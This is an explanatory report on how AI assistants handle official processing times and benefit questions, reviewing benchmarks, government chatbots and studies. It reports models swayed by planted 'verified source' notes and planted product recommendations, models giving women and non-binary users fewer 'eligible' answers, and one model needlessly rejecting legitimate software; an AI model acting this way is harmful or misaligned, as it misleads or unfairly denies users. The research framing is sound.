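German social law is more generous. Authorities have a duty to advise people on their rights. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), discusses two possible consequences of bad advice. One is a claim for damages. The other is the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, or restoration claim, under which the authority must put the person in the position she would have been in with correct advice. The restoration claim generally doesn't depend on whether the official was at fault.

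In *Bayerisches Landeserziehungsgeld für türkische Mutter* (2006), Germany's Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht) considered a Turkish mother who had not applied for a Bavarian child-raising allowance because the law and practice of the time excluded Turkish nationals. It held that a mother in her position could receive the allowance retrospectively through a restoration claim, since the authority had misinformed her. But according to the reasoning in a 2014 case, as summarized by DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, such a claim can't give someone more than the statute does.

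Richmond might therefore have lost in Germany too. An authority can treat a late application as if it were on time, but it can't undo a year of overtime. The German doctrine and the 1989 law both work best for people whose only mistake was not applying.

An assistant should defer to the right official text. A statute outranks an agency's form or web page, and a newer version outranks an older one. OPM's form dated from 1981 and the statute had changed in 1982, so anyone who compared the two in 1986 could have seen that the form was out of date. When a lot of money depends on the answer, the assistant should check the page against the law and tell the user that a printout of the page may not protect her.

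### Why no fixed correction works

Posted waiting times are often wrong, but an assistant can't correct them all by a standard amount because some are too long and others too short. Reno's posted wait of 518 days was 2.8 times the actual average of 184. In the invented office at month 10, the true wait of nine months is 1.6 times the posted 5.6.

An assistant that learned from Reno to divide the official figure by 2.8 would tell the applicant at the invented office to expect two months. If it learned from the invented office to multiply by 1.6, it would tell people in Reno to expect more than two years instead of six months. Averaging the two corrections gives a factor of 0.98, which would leave both official figures almost as wrong as before.

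Correcting each office's posted time separately would fail too. The invented office's posted time is too low at month 10, but by month 14, after a pause and a burst of hiring, it is more than double the true wait. DHS OIG found no pattern in which real field offices were faster or slower than average, and noted that an office's performance could rise or fall within a year. The size and direction of the error depend on recent changes in the queue, so the assistant needs evidence about those changes.

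### What unofficial evidence is worth

Some of the best evidence against an official figure comes from elsewhere in the government. DHS OIG could calculate real completion times because it had access to USCIS's internal case records. No forum or law firm could have done that for all 86 field offices. But this audit came out 17 months after McCaskill asked for it, and because audits are slow, they can show how a figure goes wrong but seldom describe current wait times.

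Law firms have fresher data. A firm knows when each client filed and can count those still waiting. But its clients may not be typical. They can afford a lawyer and probably submit more complete applications, although some hired a lawyer because their cases were difficult. The samples are also small. If 24 of a firm's 30 clients at one office had a decision within a year, the true share for similar applicants could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

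People usually sue only after a very long delay, so their complaints are a poor guide to the typical wait. The government's replies in these lawsuits may be more useful. An official's sworn statement that the agency has stopped deciding a category of cases is strong evidence of a hold, even if no web page mentions it. Records requests can also reveal a hold, as when the American Immigration Council uncovered the one on refugees' and asylees' cases. Such a document can be better evidence of whether a hold exists than any number of posted processing times, though it may not show how long the hold will last.

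Forum posts can be good evidence that something has changed, even though they are poor evidence of how long people wait. If the same kinds of people keep posting at the same rate, the bias in the sample stays roughly constant, and a sudden drop in reported approvals probably reflects a real drop. The San Jose office's citizenship approvals fell from 9,041 in one quarter to 317 in the same quarter a year later. If one approved applicant in 100 had posted about it, a forum would have gone from about 90 reports a quarter to about three. Readers could have noticed the drop well before USCIS published its figures for the quarter.

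Copied reports make evidence look stronger than it is. If three websites report a pause and all got it from the same lawyer's post, the assistant has only one report. It should trace each claim to its origin and give more weight to reports from people who couldn't have copied one another, such as two applicants with notices from different offices.

An assistant can use these sources without putting them above USCIS. Suppose the posted processing time is steady, but forum users have reported no approvals for two months and a lawyer reports the same for her clients. The assistant should treat a pause as more likely, but shouldn't announce that processing has stopped. It should check whether the official monthly data show a fall in completions, then tell the applicant what it found and where.

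### How models choose between sources

Current models often accept an answer because of how its source is labelled. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, which resisted, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had previously got right. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert had less effect on most of the models.

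They also found that deference to sources and deference to users work differently inside a model. In three open-weight models, they identified one pattern of internal activity linked to endorsement by a source and another to endorsement by a user. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by 11 at most. Developers who train a model not to flatter its users therefore can't assume it will also reject a misleading web page's claims.

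AI models can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when its source seems authoritative. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The more expert the person endorsing a wrong answer, the more often the models accepted it and the more confident they became. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (Reuters, 2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* study in which mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes fooled 20 models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), attributing a claim to the World Health Organization moved four models towards clearly false claims but away from absolutist ones.

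These experiments probably overstate the problem for questions about waiting times, because Kumar and Chopra counted only cases in which the model already had the right answer and gave it up. A model's own figure for a green card wait may be a year old, and the model would often be right to replace it with the official one. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that a fuller test should also measure how well models use correct sources.

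A model can resist one kind of pressure but not another. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which ignored the "verified source" notes, recommended the planted product in 21% of cases in the test by Chen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in a separate test it rejected OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, in eight out of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. A model that distrusts unofficial pages that much might also dismiss a true report of a hold.

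Models can be poor at weighing rival sources even when they notice the conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that printing a social media user's table twice could reverse a model's preference for government sources, but naming two users above a single copy did not. The models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people supporting a claim, so a rumour pasted into several pages could outweigh the USCIS website. Nothing in the tables showed which was correct, yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 4%.

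Some evidence suggests that models can adjust their trust in a source to the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models choose between papers with the same content but different journals. The models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Treating USCIS as the authority on forms but not on future waits would take a similar skill, but would be harder because both questions are about immigration.

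Telling a model to ignore the source may not be enough. Khan and colleagues found such instructions largely ineffective. A different approach had more success in *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studied 12 models searching for products, hotels and academic papers. When a model picked only one of two items, and the one from a favoured website met one requirement fewer than the one from a disfavoured website, it typically picked the worse item 68% of the time. The researchers suspected that models fill gaps in what they know about an item with preconceptions about its source. Supplying the missing information weakened the preference, as did a prompt aimed at those preconceptions.

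The information missing from a posted processing time is usually its definition. A search result that reads "21½ months, USCIS" gives a model little basis for judging the figure except the name of the agency. If the result also included a note that the figure covers only finished cases, the model would have a reason to look for the backlog as well.

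## How assistants answer these questions now

Someone with $10,000 in savings who has just lost her job might ask an assistant whether she can get SNAP. Federal law limits most households to $3,000 in assets, but 37 states and the District of Columbia don't apply an asset limit to most applicants. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* compares the answers that 44 models gave in August and September 2025. GPT-3.5 warned that the savings "may make you ineligible". Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 explained that eligibility depends on the state and named the 13 states that still had a limit.

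Propel, which builds software for people seeking benefits, tested only this one question, whose correct answer was public. Questions are harder for an assistant when the answer depends on how a particular office handles its cases.

### A test based on policy and practice

Public Benefits Bench, which Vals AI published in June 2026, covers both kinds of question. The company, which tests AI models, built it with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America, according to Vals AI's *About Vals*. The benchmark has 459 questions about SNAP from all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. For each question, policy experts validated a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. These criteria are based on practice as well as written policy, while the Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery test uses government text alone. The 2,931 criteria average between six and seven per question.

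Each question comes with details that the client doesn't mention at first. In one example, the client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and gives the size of the bonus only later. GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 grades the replies. The published scores come from 230 of the questions, which Vals AI chose at random and keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them.

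Vals AI tested 12 models with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the client questions. The table shows average scores for these 12 models on the current version of the test, and for 13 models on an earlier version, now archived.

| What the model could do | Current version | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once, without web search | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Reply once, with web search | 32.7% | 49.5% |
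| Hold a conversation, without web search | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Hold a conversation, with web search | 58.4% | 56.3% |

Vals AI has since tested more models, but only with both aids. As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 76.9%. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%.

These scores measure the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly. If a model met 77% of the criteria and its misses fell at random, only about 19% of its answers would meet every criterion. Misses probably cluster on the hard questions, so the real share is likely higher, but the score doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 answers three questions in four correctly. Vals AI itself blurred this distinction in June, when it wrote that the leading model at the time "provided correct answers" 71.7%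 of the time. An answer can also miss a criterion without being wrong, because it may only have left out a minor point.

The grading adds some error. Vals AI compared Claude Opus 4.7's grades with those of human experts on 124 criteria, and the grades matched on 80.6%. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the model failed an answer the expert had passed, so the scores may be a few points too low.

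On the other hand, they may overstate how well assistants answer in a quick chat. Claude Opus 5 worked on each question for an average of 30 minutes, not counting the client's turns, and few applicants would wait that long. Gemini 3.8 Flash took less than three and a half minutes and scored 65.3%. Good answers don't have to be expensive, though. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% at eight cents per test, compared with $3.95 for Claude Opus 5.

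### Why asking helped more than searching

In the current version, letting models hold a conversation raised the average score by 24.5 points, while web search alone added 4.5. Vals AI compares the conversation to a caseworker's interview. Whether the Indiana client's bonus matters may depend on its size and how often her employer pays one, and only she can tell the assistant those facts.

But the conversation may also help simply because the simulated client asks questions too (five in a sample conversation about Missouri), and each one gives the model another chance to meet a criterion it had missed. A real applicant might stop after the first reply.

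The advantage was also much smaller in the first version of the test, where a conversation added seven points, about the same as search. Without either aid, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% in that version and 36.6% in the current one. The test questions seem to have been the same, so the change probably comes from how Vals AI ran or graded the test. Results from both versions suggest that an assistant should ask questions as well as search, but only the current results support Vals AI's description of asking as "by far the bigger lever".

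Searching more often didn't reliably help. When models could both search and hold a conversation, Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%. Two of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly worse with search than without it, with or without conversation.

### Unpublished procedures and recent changes

Vals AI saw models struggle with questions about local procedure, and search can't help much with these. If an office hasn't published how it reschedules a missed interview, the model can't find the procedure by searching. Searching may even do harm, because the model is likely to find the federal rule or another county's page and could present that as the answer.

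Models also had trouble with rules that had changed recently. They scored lower on average on questions about the immigrant eligibility rules in the 2025 tax and spending law, though questions about exceptions to the same law's work requirements ranked in the upper half. Vals AI suspects this is because people had written much more about the work requirements, which gave the models more to learn from. Search should help because the new rules are public, but soon after a change most web pages still describe the old rule, and the model has to identify which page is newer.

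The same two weaknesses appear in Britain. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers to the 22 questions in the first phase were reliable. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four.

Vals AI's explanations are plausible, but its scores by topic only weakly support them. Vals AI names card replacement and missed interviews as topics on which every model falls short, yet questions about benefit cards averaged 60.3% and those about interviews 59.9%, both slightly above the overall average of 58.4%. These topics may mix questions about local procedure with easier ones about published rules. Scores were also similar in states where counties or regions run SNAP (a median of 57.9%) and in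 those where the state does (59.9%), even though local offices have more discretion in the first group. Vals AI suggests that models may have seen more about the county-run states in training because some of them, such as California and New York, are very large.

Many of the topic scores come from very few questions. The lowest, 41.2% for questions about denials, comes from three questions, and the highest, 86.1% for certification periods (how long a household stays eligible before it has to renew), comes from two. A fourth question about denials with a score of 90% would have raised that average to 53%. Only six questions were about immigration status. Scores for the four topics with at least 20 questions range only from 54.8% to 60.3%, although Vals AI concludes from the spread of more than 40 points across all topics that a question's topic is a good guide to its difficulty.

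### Wrong answers that sound like right ones

An assistant that doesn't know a local procedure could at least sound unsure about it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this without prompting. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without hedging, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.

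The models hedged more often when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be much use. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so someone who double-checked only the hedged answers would have caught about a quarter of the errors.

The researchers summarise this with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Given one wrong answer and one right answer picked at random, it is the chance of identifying the wrong one by choosing whichever sounds less certain, or by tossing a coin if they sound equally certain. A score of 1 means that this method always works, and 0.5 means that it is no better than tossing a coin every time. The models scored 0.56. The score is low because in about 70% of such pairs, either both answers would have a hedge or neither would, so the choice would usually depend on the coin.

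The 75.3% figure may count some mildly hedged answers as unhedged, because the researchers sorted answers into three levels of certainty and put those with words like "likely" or "generally" in the middle level with plain statements. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were openly assertive, with words like "definitely". The researchers also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats, and ran them with little or no reasoning before the reply. The questions came from tests of trivia, geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions, so the results may not apply to questions about waiting times or benefits. The researchers tested no proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

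In a second part of the study, which bears more closely on official answers, Sadi and colleagues asked each question with its key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" is impossible to answer reliably without knowing that the chief is Geronimo. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. When they answered anyway, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when they had the full question. They hedged those wrong guesses about as often as their other wrong answers, and they mentioned the missing detail or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of their attempts.

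"How long will my green card take?" is similarly incomplete, because it leaves out the category and the office. An assistant that assumes an employment-based application without saying so could tell a refugee 21½ months when the posted time for her category is apparently five and a half years. She would have no way to tell that the figure was for someone else, whereas an answer that began "If your employer is sponsoring you" would let her see this immediately.

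### How the user's writing changes the answer

An assistant may also give different answers to people who ask the same question. Kearney, Binns and Gal tested this in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), using two open-weight models, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset called PRISM, which also records each person's gender, ethnicity and age. They placed each conversation before each of 100 questions about eligibility for US government benefits, and required a yes or no answer to each of the roughly 800,000 resulting prompts.

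The questions covered 50 benefits, with one question per benefit about someone who qualified and one about someone who didn't. Every question contained all the facts the model needed, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. But both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible than to tell men. The average shift appears to be small, perhaps a percentage point where a model was otherwise undecided. It could still matter when millions of people ask, and no individual user could detect it.

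The researchers took the eligibility rules from USAGov, a federal website. Their finding doesn't depend on whether the site was correct, because they measured whether a model gave different people the same answer. An assistant that repeats an outdated official rule to some users and corrects it for others treats them unequally, whatever rule the offices actually follow.

The title may slightly overstate the role of writing style. Some PRISM users may have told the chatbot their gender or age, and Kearney and colleagues didn't separate these conversations from those in which word choice was the model's only evidence. The yes-or-no format is artificial, and so is the jump from an unrelated topic to a benefit question. A newer model that explains its reasoning and asks questions might be more consistent, but someone would have to test it.

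Public Benefits Bench couldn't detect this problem because GPT-5.5 writes all the clients' messages. A model's score on the benchmark may not apply equally to applicants who write very differently.

### Assistants that run on official text

Governments now offer their own AI assistants. The United States launched America.gov in September 2026, and the administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility, but it can't yet file applications (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). Singapore is testing a similar chatbot, which its government says won't replace helplines (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official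 information more accessible*, 2026).

Britain and Canada have published more about how well their assistants work. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two pilots. Nearly all of them used a web version, and 641 used the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government opened the chatbot to everyone with the app, which had 563,000 registered users.

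The pilots also led the team to let GOV.UK Chat ask users what they mean. Some users on the website had received no answer because their questions were too vague for the chatbot to answer with confidence. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of questions within its scope received an accurate answer.

Like GOV.UK Chat, Canada's AI Answers uses only government websites. It downloads the relevant pages when a question comes in, so it can use a page that changed that morning. When the government announced its budget in November 2025, the team added special instructions within an hour, and every public question about the announcement received a clear and accurate answer. The Government of Canada has published results for three trials:

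| Trial | Questions | Accuracy | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

Immigration was the most common subject in the first two trials. In the second, evaluators rated only 80.5% of answers as fully correct and useful, and about one in seven counted as accurate but fell short of that standard. According to FWD50 (2026), a session description from a digital government conference, the team had run a fourth trial by July 2026, and experts from 15 departments had helped check the answers.

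### What "accurate" means in these trials

Neither government's accuracy figure measures what happened to the user afterwards. In Britain, accuracy means agreement with the official text. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* specifies that every fact must match GOV.UK sources. The team's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, compares the chatbot's output with an expected one. The test is still strict, since an answer that covers only part of the question often counts as inaccurate.

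But it can't detect an official answer that misleads. Suppose a builder in England asks when the council will decide on his application for two new houses, and the chatbot replies that the limit is eight weeks. An assessor would find that this matches the law, even though councils decided only 38% of minor applications within the limit in early 2026. The ministry publishes that percentage too, but in a statistical release that the chatbot may not use. Trendall reports that the chatbot draws on 80,000 pages of guidance, out of 700,000 on the whole site.

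The results may also exclude questions about practice. If GOV.UK has no guidance on how long a particular council takes, the question is presumably out of scope, so failing to answer it wouldn't lower the 88%.

In Canada, experts from the departments judge the answers, and they can notice when the official page is wrong. While checking answers, the employment department found that one of its pages had outdated instructions for submitting forms. Accuracy there therefore means something closer to agreement with what the department knows than with what the page says. This is a better standard because staff may know of a change before anyone updates the website. Still, an expert can check an answer about a waiting time against the current official figure, but can't know how long the person who asked will wait.

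A government still has good reason to restrict its chatbot to its published text, since anyone can check the answer and a department can correct a page that turns out to be wrong. The accuracy figures are probably a fair guide for questions that the official text settles, such as which form to file, but a poor guide for questions about how long something will take.

Canada's user feedback comes closer to measuring outcomes. The Government of Canada (2026) tells departments to judge an AI help application by both its accuracy and how many people report that it solved their problem. In the first AI Answers trial, 22% of those who gave feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit an office. Over the three trials, positive feedback fell from 88% to 65% while accuracy rose. The third trial covered more complex topics, which may explain the fall, but the figures show that an accurate answer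 doesn't always satisfy the person who asked.

Feedback given right after an answer can also be too favourable. The woman who applied to the invented office at month 10 would probably have been pleased to hear "5.6 months", and would not have learned that it was wrong until half a year later. The British team asked 15 people to keep a diary of their use of GOV.UK Chat for one week. That is long enough to find out whether people reached the right form, but too short to find out whether the benefit or permit came when they expected it.

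## How to word the answer and what people do with it

An assistant could have given the woman who applied to the invented office at month 10 a better answer than "5.6 months". The office publishes its posted time, how it defines that time, its backlog and the number of cases it decides each month. An assistant that finds all four still has to turn them into a reply she can use.

### Three replies to the same applicant

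Suppose she writes that she is about to send in her application and asks how long it will take. One assistant repeats the posted time:

> The current processing time at your office is 5.6 months, so you can expect a decision about five and a half months after you file. You can follow your case on the office's website.

Another gives no estimate:

> It's hard to say how long your application will take because waiting times differ from case to case and can change without notice. You can get the latest information from the office's website or an immigration lawyer.

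A third works from the backlog:

> It will probably take about nine months if you file now, but I'd plan for anything from eight to twelve. The office's website gives 5.6 months this month because 80% of the cases it decided in the past six months took that long or less. Those people joined a shorter queue than you will. About 9,000 cases are now ahead of yours, and the office decides about 1,000 a month. It could take closer to eight months if some of the people ahead of you drop out. A three-month pause would make it twelve, and it could take even longer if the office starts putting other cases first. If the monthly number of decisions on the office's statistics page falls well below 1,000, your wait will probably be longer. I'd send your application as soon as it's complete, because the queue is growing. I'd also try to avoid giving notice on your flat or buying tickets you can't change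 until you have a decision.

If the office keeps up its current pace, she'll have her decision after nine months. She has to make plans before then, and the replies leave her in very different positions.

| What she has to decide | After "5.6 months" | After "times differ" | After "about nine months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to renew her lease | Six months, which is too short | She has to guess | Nine months, with an option to extend |
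| What start date to offer a new employer | Month 6 or 7 | She can't offer one | Month 10, or month 13 if there is a pause |
| Whether to worry if she has heard nothing by month 7 | She thinks something has gone wrong | She can't tell | She knows this is normal |
| What to do if the office announces a three-month pause | She expects a decision in month 8 or 9 | She can't tell | She expects a decision in month 12 |

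The second reply also sends her to the website, so she may end up making the first column's mistakes anyway.

The third reply is several times as long as the others. But its first line contains the estimate and the range, so someone who stops reading there still gets the most useful part.

### How to build the answer

The assistant starts with its best estimate and a range. In the third reply, one end of the range assumes people drop out of the queue, and the other assumes a pause. The range reflects what might happen at the office, not differences between applicants. This office takes cases in order, and everyone who files that day will wait about the same time, so a tidy application won't get her a decision in eight months instead of twelve.

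The official figure comes next, with its date and what it measures. She is likely to see it on the website, and if the assistant hasn't mentioned it, she could reasonably conclude that the assistant missed it.

Then the assistant explains, usually in one sentence, why its estimate differs from the official figure. This helps her see whether the explanation applies to her. A friend who filed four months earlier could read "those people joined a shorter queue than you will" and realise the nine months don't apply to him.

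After that, she needs to know what would change the estimate and where to look for it. "Check the website" is too vague. The third reply includes one number to check, the page that lists it, and the level at which she should start to worry.

The last part of the answer is an action that makes sense whether the estimate is right or wrong. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long AI replies, notes that cues about uncertainty help readers notice it but can leave them unsure what to do next. Here the action is to file promptly, because the backlog is growing by 500 cases a month and each month she delays filing pushes her decision back by a month and a half.

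The same parts work for a question about benefits. A family in Georgia that asks whether it will get food assistance within 30 days could be told:

> You may well not hear within 30 days. The law gives the state that long for most applications, but Georgia processed only 61% on time in fiscal year 2025. That figure also includes urgent cases, which have a seven-day limit. It would help to send in your payslips now and keep your phone on for the interview. You may also want to find your nearest food bank in case you need it. If you've heard nothing by day 31, you have grounds to complain.

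### When the official page is all there is

Sometimes the assistant finds the posted time and nothing else. It can't estimate the wait from a backlog it doesn't know, and adding a few months to be safe could make the answer worse. A short reply is better:

> The office's latest figure is 5.6 months, which means it finished 80% of its recently decided cases within that time. I couldn't find how many people are waiting now, so I don't know whether your case will be faster or slower. I'd treat the figure as a rough guide and avoid committing to anything that depends on a decision by then. The office may be able to tell you how many cases it has pending.

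This answer tells her less than the estimate of nine months would, but she knows what is missing and whom to ask. When a current official page settles the question, such as which form to file, the assistant doesn't need to hedge even this much.

### When to ask a question first

An assistant should ask a clarifying question before answering if the possible answers differ enough to change the user's plans and nothing in the conversation shows which one applies. Visa category is usually worth asking about, and the office handling the case often is too, but whether the applicant has a lawyer probably isn't.

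OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidance on how its models should behave, gives one example of when to assume and one of when to ask. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, state that assumption and offer to help with another Rochester. If someone asks who is on the Giants' roster and nothing suggests which team he means, the model should ask. OpenAI wants the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt an answer.

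For green cards, the assistant can often give the posted times and ask which one applies: "If your employer is sponsoring you, the posted time is 21½ months. If you came as a refugee, it's about five and a half years. Which applies to you?" With a dozen categories, listing every time would be tedious, and it's better to just ask which category the person is in.

Follow-up questions raised models' scores in Vals AI's tests on food assistance, but they can also make people check the replies less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions from the assistant before it made recommendations. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke one of the task's requirements. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent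 less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

People were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision the assistant had asked them about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock herself or hire an installer. If she chooses to hire one, it might then recommend an installer who can't come before her deadline. The recommendation matches her answer, which may be why the missed deadline is easy to overlook.

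An applicant who has just told the assistant her visa category could make the same mistake. She gets a figure for the right category but may not notice that it is a year old. The effect might be weaker when someone's own green card is at stake, since the participants' purchases were imaginary. But an assistant that has asked a clarifying question should still give the date and definition of its figures as clearly as one that hasn't.

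### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. It lists outdated information and predictions about the future among the causes of uncertainty. A model that isn't confident of a fact should look it up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential.

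OpenAI would probably reject the reply that gives no estimate. In one of the document's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. Answering that it's hard to say and that everything is speculation counts as a violation. The approved reply gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

The third reply fits OpenAI's guidance on numbers. OpenAI wants models to use words such as "about", round uncertain quantities and give ranges where appropriate, but by default not to state their uncertainty as a percentage. "About nine months, perhaps eight to twelve" is fine, but "a 74% chance of a decision within eight months" is not, unless the user or developer asks for it.

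The Model Spec doesn't specify how to answer when an official figure is accurate but measures something other than what the user asked about. Its closest example is a question about the population of Paraguay. OpenAI marks the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as a violation because it is likely out of date, and approves an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, which the website Worldometer based on United Nations data. Models may therefore use a newer estimate from elsewhere instead of a government's own count. But the second number is 14% higher, which is far too much growth for about two years, so the two sources must also differ in how they arrived at their totals. The newer date doesn't show which total is more accurate.

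The rule against lying by omission solves only part of the problem. A model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, so an assistant that has seen the backlog of 9,000 and mentions only 5.6 months arguably breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't apply to an assistant that never looked for the backlog, because it had nothing to withhold. The instruction to look things up doesn't help much either, because it applies when the model lacks confidence, and a model can be fully confident that the office posts 5.6 months.

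OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is hard to apply to a forecast. If the third reply gives eight to twelve months and the decision takes thirteen, it is unclear whether the reply counts as a hedged wrong answer, and is therefore worse than no answer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the document. The August 2026 update adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises could apply to a user who writes, "Since it takes 5.6 months, when should I give notice on my flat?" In the 2025 text, OpenAI acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully follow the guidance.

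### How a wrong suggestion affects a caseworker

People often can't tell when an assistant is wrong, even if they work in the field. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP. They first built 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. They drew the topics from federal data on common errors in SNAP cases and used GPT-4 to draft the questions. At least two experts who had audited SNAP cases for state governments verified each answer.

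In the experiment, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 questions from this set. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

Without suggestions, caseworkers got 49% right. With suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate, they scored 8 points higher, and with suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, they scored 27 points higher. So even mediocre suggestions helped on average, but each wrong one did harm. For the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the shares of correct answers were:

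| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On an easy question, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time to break even. On hard questions, where the caseworkers knew little to begin with, 17% would be enough. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four.

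A real chatbot may not be far above that threshold. The one the company Nava built for these caseworkers got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. On a subset of 89 questions, its score fell from 85% to 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their impression of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and its quality made no clear difference to how often they agreed with it. They also ignored good advice, and on hard questions those who received only correct suggestions still got 35% wrong.

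These results come from demanding conditions. Gosciak and colleagues chose hard questions and the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. In an office, a caseworker could open the manual, although she might not have time.

The results suggest an assistant should be careful not to talk people out of what they know. A caseworker who has watched her local office reschedule interviews for years probably knows its procedure better than the assistant does. A reply could give the state's rule and add, "If your office has been doing it differently, go by what you've seen and ask them to confirm." Referring an applicant to a caseworker doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since experienced staff got about half of these difficult questions wrong without help.

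### How readers interpret words and numbers

A hedge can help only if the reader understands it roughly as the assistant meant it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that AI systems usually express uncertainty in words such as "likely" and "possible", and that people interpret these words differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that "possible" can mean any probability from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

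People also take the same probability word to mean a higher chance when the event is common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are more severe. So someone who would lose her job over a delay could read "a delay is possible" as close to a prediction, while someone with nothing planned could read it as a formality.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on how it began:

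| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few people would expect a 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", and it could be due to chance. The listed percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings. The gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance, even with so few ratings.

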